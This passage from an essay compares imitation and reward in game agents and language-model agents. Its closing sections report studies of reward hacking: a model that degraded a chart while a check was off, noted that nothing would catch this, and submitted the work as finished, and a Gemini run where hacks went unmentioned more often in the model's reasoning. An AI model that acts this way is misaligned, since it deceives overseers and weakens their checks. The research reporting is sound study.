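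Unlike AlphaStar, DORA could search one turn ahead for good moves, because it could calculate exactly what any set of orders would lead to. To discover new moves, it took promising ones, changed the orders of a few neighbouring units at random, and kept a change if it did better against the opponent's expected play. This method of discovering moves raised its Elo from 927 to 1,023. Improvements to the network raised it more, from 898 to 1,123. So it would be misleading to credit DORA's success to reward and scale alone, even though it had no human games to learn from.

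AlphaStar's own comparison is still the strongest evidence against emphasizing reward and scale. With the same reward, starting weights and number of steps, the agent finished 520 points lower without the KL penalty and z. Longer training might have closed the gap.

### When does staying close to human play help?

Vinyals and colleagues called human data critical, and Wang and colleagues argue that many human strategies are extremely difficult to discover from scratch. DORA's result in two-player Diplomacy is the strongest evidence against treating this as a general rule. It is stronger evidence than AlphaGo Zero's result because Diplomacy has a vast number of possible actions, and stronger than OpenAI Five's because DORA had no shaped reward.

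Full Diplomacy has seven players, who must cooperate to make progress although only one can win outright. In the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they must cooperate through their moves. For example, one player's army can support another's attack, but only if their orders match exactly. The researchers tested DORA against SearchBot, which combined a network trained on human games with a one-turn search. They also tested an agent that started from human games and kept using a human-trained network to suggest moves during self-play. If all seven players are equally good, each should average 14.3%.

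| One copy of | Against six copies of | Average score |
|---|---|---:|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| Agent that started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Agent that started from human games | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |

The outsider did badly in nearly every case, including when both sides were DORA. Bakhtin and colleagues found that agents from two runs of DORA played poorly together, even though the runs differed only in their random seed. The agents had probably learned different conventions for cooperating, much as one country drives on the left and another on the right. The reward, human data and choice of opponents can't explain that difference, because all three were the same in both runs.

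A year later, the team tested whether staying close to human play would help. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained an agent, Diplodocus, to maximise its expected score minus a KL penalty for moving away from a policy that imitates people. The parameter $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. During training and search, the program modelled all the players with a mixture of small and large values of $\lambda$, but it used a small value to choose its own move. It therefore predicted fairly human-like moves from the other players and chose its own mostly to score well.

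The team compared several agents with the same network design, in games against a mixture of other programs:

| Agent | Use of human games | Average score |
|---|---|---:|
| DORA | None | 13% |
| DNVI | Starting weights | 15% |
| DNVI-NPU | Starting weights, plus human-like suggestions for moves during self-play | 20% |
| Diplodocus-High | KL penalty during training, with larger $\lambda$ | 28% |
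| Diplodocus-Low | KL penalty during training, with a wider range of $\lambda$ | 29% |

As with AlphaStar, starting from weights trained on human play added little by itself, and most of the gain came when human play continued to influence training. Because the same pattern appeared in such a different game, AlphaStar's result is less likely to have been a quirk of StarCraft or of one set of short runs.

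The team then entered four agents in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. The two versions of Diplodocus had average scores of 27% and 26%, while DORA's was 13%. Among the 43 participants who played at least five games, Diplodocus-High ranked first by Elo, Diplodocus-Low third and DORA 32nd. The top positions are uncertain because each agent played only 50 games, but DORA's poor result is consistent with its results in the games between programs.

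A fourth agent, BRBot, averaged 23%. During training, it had no KL penalty on its own play, but its opponents all imitated people, so it doesn't fit neatly under either heading. The results don't show a clear difference between BRBot and Diplodocus, and much of the benefit of human data may have come from practising against human-like players.

This doesn't apply directly to AlphaStar, because StarCraft is a balanced two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that in such games, ideal self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can beat on average, with no need for human conventions. They count Dota as equivalent because teammates share all their information. Human data can speed up the search for good strategies in these games, but it shouldn't be necessary with unlimited training. In a game that requires cooperation with people, even unlimited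 self-play could settle on the wrong conventions.

### How much did the opponents matter?

Wang and colleagues found ordinary self-play insufficient for StarCraft and built a league, as DeepMind had. DeepMind's exploiters added 284 points, which is the best evidence that opponent design improved skill and didn't just change style.

In DeepMind's experiments, plain self-play finished only 21 Elo points below the mixture of current and past opponents, which is the strongest evidence against a large role for opponent design. OpenAI Five also beat the world champions without any exploiters. If skill means performance against typical strong opponents, much of it seems possible without a league.

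A program can beat well-prepared experts and still have serious weaknesses. DORA, trained entirely by self-play, beat top players in two-player Diplomacy, even though they could play as many practice games against it as they liked. Bakhtin and colleagues then froze DORA and trained an exploiter to beat it. The exploiter won 90.5% of their games, and still won 85.8% when DORA searched for additional moves during play. A league might therefore deserve little credit for an agent's victories over people but a great deal for its resistance to an opponent trained to exploit it.

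## Do language-model agents divide the work between imitation and reward in the same way?

Language-model agents are programs in which a language model completes a task by taking actions, such as running code or searching the web. Developers train them in the same order as AlphaStar, with imitation first and reinforcement learning afterwards. But both stages are quite different from AlphaStar's, so AlphaStar may be a misleading guide to what reward does to these agents.

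### The two sequences side by side

A language model first learns to predict human text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The loss is the same as in AlphaStar's imitation stage, except that the model predicts the next token instead of a player's next action. The resulting model is called a base model. Developers usually fine-tune the base model on a smaller set of good answers, much as DeepMind fine-tuned AlphaStar on games won by strong players.

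The reward in the next stage can come from several sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a second network learns to predict which ones they prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward. For mathematics and logic, rewards based on software checks of the model's output have become the dominant method, according to *Where and What to Reward?* (2026). The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists correct answers, passed tests, valid proofs and simulator scores as examples of such rewards.

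| Stage | AlphaStar | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 971,000 replays of one game | Human text on almost every subject |
| Narrower imitation | 16,000 games won by strong players | Selected examples of good answers |
| Reward | Winning, plus pseudo-rewards for following z | Human preferences, checked answers, tests |
| Pull towards the earlier policy | KL penalty throughout | KL penalty in some runs, none in others |
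| Opponents | A league that kept improving | Usually none |

The breadth of the pretraining text matters because a base model may have seen a method explained many times, in many settings, before being rewarded for using it. AlphaStar could only have learned what StarCraft players do by imitating their replays. The lack of an opponent also matters, because a maths problem doesn't get harder as the model improves.

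Many reasoning models learn by GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which replaces AlphaStar's value function with something simpler. The model writes a group of $G$ answers to the same problem, and each answer's advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If one answer out of eight is correct, its advantage is about 2.6 and each wrong answer's is about −0.4.

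*Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) points out two weaknesses of this kind of training. First, every step of an answer gets the same advantage, so a good idea is penalized as much as the arithmetic slip that follows it. AlphaStar's value function and UPGO could separate a good attack from the blunder that wasted it. Second, if all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

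The second weakness is the Banshee problem again. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, 85% of groups of eight attempts will contain no successes. Imitation has to make success common enough for reward to reinforce it, as the replays did for AlphaStar.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or make existing ones reliable?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with a measure called pass@k. The model gets $k$ attempts at a problem, and the problem counts as solved if any of them is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the expected result is

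$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose training makes a model much better at one problem but causes it to lose another that it used to solve occasionally:

| | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chance per attempt, problem A | 20% | 90% |
| Chance per attempt, problem B | 2% | 0% |
| Average pass@1 | 11% | 45% |
| Average pass@128 | 96% | 50% |

With one attempt, the trained model looks four times as good. With 128 attempts, the base model solves nearly twice as many problems.

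Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models scored higher when $k$ was small, but the base models overtook them as $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and maths problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine percentage points ahead at $k = 128$. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

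The checker tests only the final answer, so lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' success. To find out, the team read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On one set of maths problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems they checked. Programming problems are hard to solve by luck because the code has to pass every test.

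The team concluded that the trained models' reasoning was already present in their base models, and that reinforcement learning had mostly made it easier to sample. By contrast, training a model to imitate a stronger model's reasoning raised pass@k at every $k$ they tested.

*ProRL*, an Nvidia paper from the same year, reached the opposite conclusion. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on maths, programming, science and logic puzzles. They used a KL penalty to pull the model towards a reference policy, but periodically replaced that policy with a recent copy of the model. The trained model solved some problems that the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had, and the gains tended to be largest where the starting model was weakest.

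These results are compatible if short training mainly strengthens abilities the base model already has, while longer, more varied training can add new ones. Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model trained for longer would overtake the base model. However, *ProRL* started from a model that had already imitated a stronger reasoning model, so it is not a clean test of what reward can add to ordinary text prediction.

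Newer work has focused on problems that models stop solving after training. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) found that these were mostly problems the base model solves only rarely. A small group of attempts at such a problem often contains no success, so training has no correct solution to reinforce. The paper proposes training normally on problems the frozen base model solves often enough, and keeping the policy close to the base model on those it solves less often. In a study of 3,000 problems, this method preserved rare correct solutions that ordinary GRPO lost.

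The remedy has the same purpose as AlphaStar's KL penalty, but a KL penalty doesn't reliably preserve rare solutions in language models. When Yue and colleagues applied a weak KL penalty to every problem, pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 fell sharply. AlphaStar's 380-point gain from the penalty is therefore poor evidence of what the same penalty will do elsewhere.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a way to add abilities deliberately. It uses repeated sampling to find problems at or beyond the model's limit, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then applies reinforcement learning. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for three model families. The division of labour is close to that in StarCraft Commander, where the agent learned the reaper rush from human games and became good at it through reward. The result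 also supports Yue and colleagues' view of ordinary training, since the new reasoning came from the teacher.

Reliability and ability are hard to separate in long tasks. If a task needs 50 correct steps in a row and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, it finishes about once in 70,000 attempts. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it finishes in 60% of attempts. The model could already do each step, but the higher reliability lets it complete a task that it couldn't complete in practice before.

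AlphaStar is an extreme case of this. Its final Protoss agent was rated 2,668 points above the supervised policy, which by Blizzard's formula would win about one game in 750,000 against it. No realistic number of attempts would close that gap. The formula is unreliable for such lopsided matches, but by the standard of pass@256, reinforcement learning clearly gave AlphaStar abilities that imitation had not. So the pattern Yue and colleagues found does not hold for every system trained by imitation and then reward. Their tasks had short solutions and no improving opponents, and their training runs were far smaller than AlphaStar's, which lasted 44 days.

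### What happens when language models play themselves?

A group of answers gives GRPO no training signal if all of them are right or all are wrong, so a fixed set of problems becomes less useful as the model improves. AlphaStar's league avoided this problem by choosing suitable opponents. One of its weightings was $x(1-x)$, where $x$ is the agent's probability of beating an opponent, which is zero when the agent always wins or always loses.

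*Absolute Zero* (2025) gives the job of choosing problems to the model. A single network writes small programming problems and also solves them, while a computer runs the code to check the answers. Some problems ask for a program's output, some for an input that would produce a given output, and some for the program itself. If $\bar r$ is the share of attempts that solve a problem, the network's reward for proposing it is

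$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1 \\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The proposer earns 0.9 for a problem solved in one attempt out of ten, and 0.1 for one solved in nine out of ten. Impossible problems earn nothing, which stops the proposer from writing nonsense. An AlphaStar exploiter, by contrast, would have been rewarded just as much for an unbeatable strategy as for a beatable one.

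Trained this way, a model with seven billion parameters did better overall on maths and programming tests than comparable models trained on tens of thousands of problems written by people. The paper's claim to use no external data applies only to the reinforcement learning. The network had already learned to program from human code, so it is closer to AlphaStar than to OpenAI Five.

*SPIRAL* (2025) trained a four-billion-parameter base model by having it play copies of itself at simple games with a winner and a loser. Training on Kuhn poker, a three-card version of poker, improved its results on maths and general reasoning tests by more than 8%, although the training included no maths. The model also improved more than one that had imitated 25,000 expert games. Poker may have strengthened general habits that the model had learned from text, such as working through cases, though it presumably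 didn't teach the model any maths. AlphaStar's skills couldn't transfer in this way because its network could only play StarCraft.

The choice of opponent also matters for language-model agents. *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (2025) compared opponents ranging from random play to a search program allowed 1,000 simulations per move, and chose self-play. A weak model rarely beats a very strong opponent, so it has few wins to learn from, as with AlphaStar's struggling exploiters.

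A full league is rarer. The closest thing may be Digital Red Queen, described in *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026). A language model writes programs that fight for survival inside a simulated computer's memory, and each new program competes against all the earlier winners. The method also deliberately keeps a variety of programs, as AlphaStar's exploiters and resets did. But only the programs evolve, while the language model stays the same. The method is therefore evidence that a growing population of opponents can drive a search, but not that a league improves a language model.

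### Silver and Sutton's case for experience

David Silver and Richard Sutton, who had co-written "Reward is enough", argued in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that imitation is reaching its limits, because high-quality human data is finite and a system that learns only from people can't easily discover what people don't know. They want agents that learn over long periods from the results of their own actions. The reward would come from measurable effects in the world, such as exam results for a tutoring agent or heart rate for a health agent, instead of a person's opinion of an answer.

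"Welcome to the Era of Experience" gives the example of AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves theorems. AlphaProof began with around 100,000 proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker. This shows how experience can extend human data, but AlphaProof is also another system that started with imitation.

Silver has since founded Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that chose Google Cloud to supply the processors for what it calls "superlearners" (Adshead, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*). By September 2026 investors valued it at $5 billion, and it aimed to reach superintelligence with the methods DeepMind had used in games (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*). The six new "cofounders" include Wojciech Czarnecki and Junhyuk Oh,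 who both worked on AlphaStar. Their experience makes the company a serious test of this approach, but its funding and staff are not evidence that the approach will work.

In July 2026 Richard Sutton left John Carmack's company Keen to start Oak Lab, which aims to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts (Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). He and his co-founder Khurram Javed call training on synthetic data "a big mistake", according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. They argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its approximations.

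By that standard, neither game program is a good model for the future. Both did all their learning inside a perfect copy of the game, and OpenAI stopped training OpenAI Five before members of the public found that it was weak against split-pushing.

OpenAI Five still supports Silver and Sutton's argument better than AlphaStar does, because it learned to move and fight without imitating people. But it relied on a hand-written reward and scripts, and on 45,000 years of play. An agent that has to wait for a patient's heart rate to change can't collect that much experience in ten months unless it works with huge numbers of patients or in a simulator.

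Of the game-playing agents, AlphaStar is the strongest objection to training on reward alone, since it learned so little in DeepMind's short run without human data. When it did start from human data, it ended up far above the average level of the players it had imitated, which counts against the idea that such a start holds an agent down to a human level. Imitation is probably an efficient way to get an agent to the point where it can learn from reward, and it helps less the more easily the agent could succeed by chance. A language model facing hard research problems is very unlikely to succeed by chance.

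Another objection is that the reward may be a poor measure of the goal. StarCraft has an unambiguous result that the agent can't fake, but a health agent rewarded for lowering resting heart rate could recommend beta blockers to everyone. Silver and Sutton suggest letting user feedback adjust which measurements count, so that people could correct a bad reward. They also accept that agents acting for long periods would leave people fewer chances to intervene, and that agents could become harder to understand as they move away from human ways of thinking.

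### Does reward now shape aims as well as skills?

A model can earn reward by exploiting any weakness it finds in its grader, a problem AlphaStar never had. A test suite or an automated marker is in some ways like a frozen opponent, and a model that trains against it is in the position of an exploiter. KataGo's losses show how much an adversary can find in a frozen target. But that adversary's task was to beat KataGo, and developers don't want a model to beat its grader.

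A model that exploits a grader may have learned only a habit, such as writing special cases for tests. *Why do models task game*, a post from August 2026, tested this possibility on DeepSeek v4 Pro. One task required the model to render a chart in under 150 milliseconds without changing how it looked. An automatic check of both requirements was temporarily off. In 2 of 77 runs, the model met the time limit by degrading the chart, wrote in its reasoning that nothing would catch this, and submitted the work as finished.

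The researchers restarted one of these runs from just before the final decision. When they added a message that the check was working again, the cheating disappeared. A similar message that the check was still off made little difference. A fixed habit of submitting work doesn't explain this result, because the model's behaviour depended on whether cheating would succeed. Neither the AlphaStar team nor the OpenAI Five team reported an intervention like this on its program.

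That doesn't make the model a simple reward maximiser. In another task, one of six tests was wrong, so the model could pass them all only by cheating. It cheated more often when a single failure meant a score of zero than when it could keep 5/6 of the score honestly. A reward maximiser would do this too, but how often it cheated should also depend on the size of the partial score, and for the model it didn't. The researchers speculate that the model cheats more when the outcome seems unfair.

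The model's own explanations are also unreliable. Before cheating, it often wrote things like "I just want to pass". Making it write something else at that point lowered the rate of cheating by about five percentage points, but the uncertainty range included zero.

These experiments used a finished model, so they don't show which stage of training was responsible. Human text has many examples of people trying to pass tests, and a model could have learned the aim from them. Højmark and colleagues have better evidence for the role of reward. They compared versions of o3 from the same run and found that the later one depended far more on what it believed about its grader. They also note that several leading models have reasoned unprompted during training about what their graders would reward.

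Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* attributes the safety properties of Google's Gemini models to supervised fine-tuning, the stage where a model imitates selected answers. This suggests that imitation can supply some of a model's restraint as well as much of its skill, so reward is not the only source of its aims or abilities.

Reward can also change how much of a model's behaviour shows in its written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning. According to Google's safety report, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26% over the run, while words to do with hacking became 61% less common in its reasoning. The share of hacks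 that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, the number that went unmentioned roughly quadrupled.

This was a small run that wasn't part of any production model. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. It is much weaker evidence that the model was trying to hide anything, because training would have reduced the mentions whether the model had worked out that they lowered its reward or had simply become less likely to write the penalised words.
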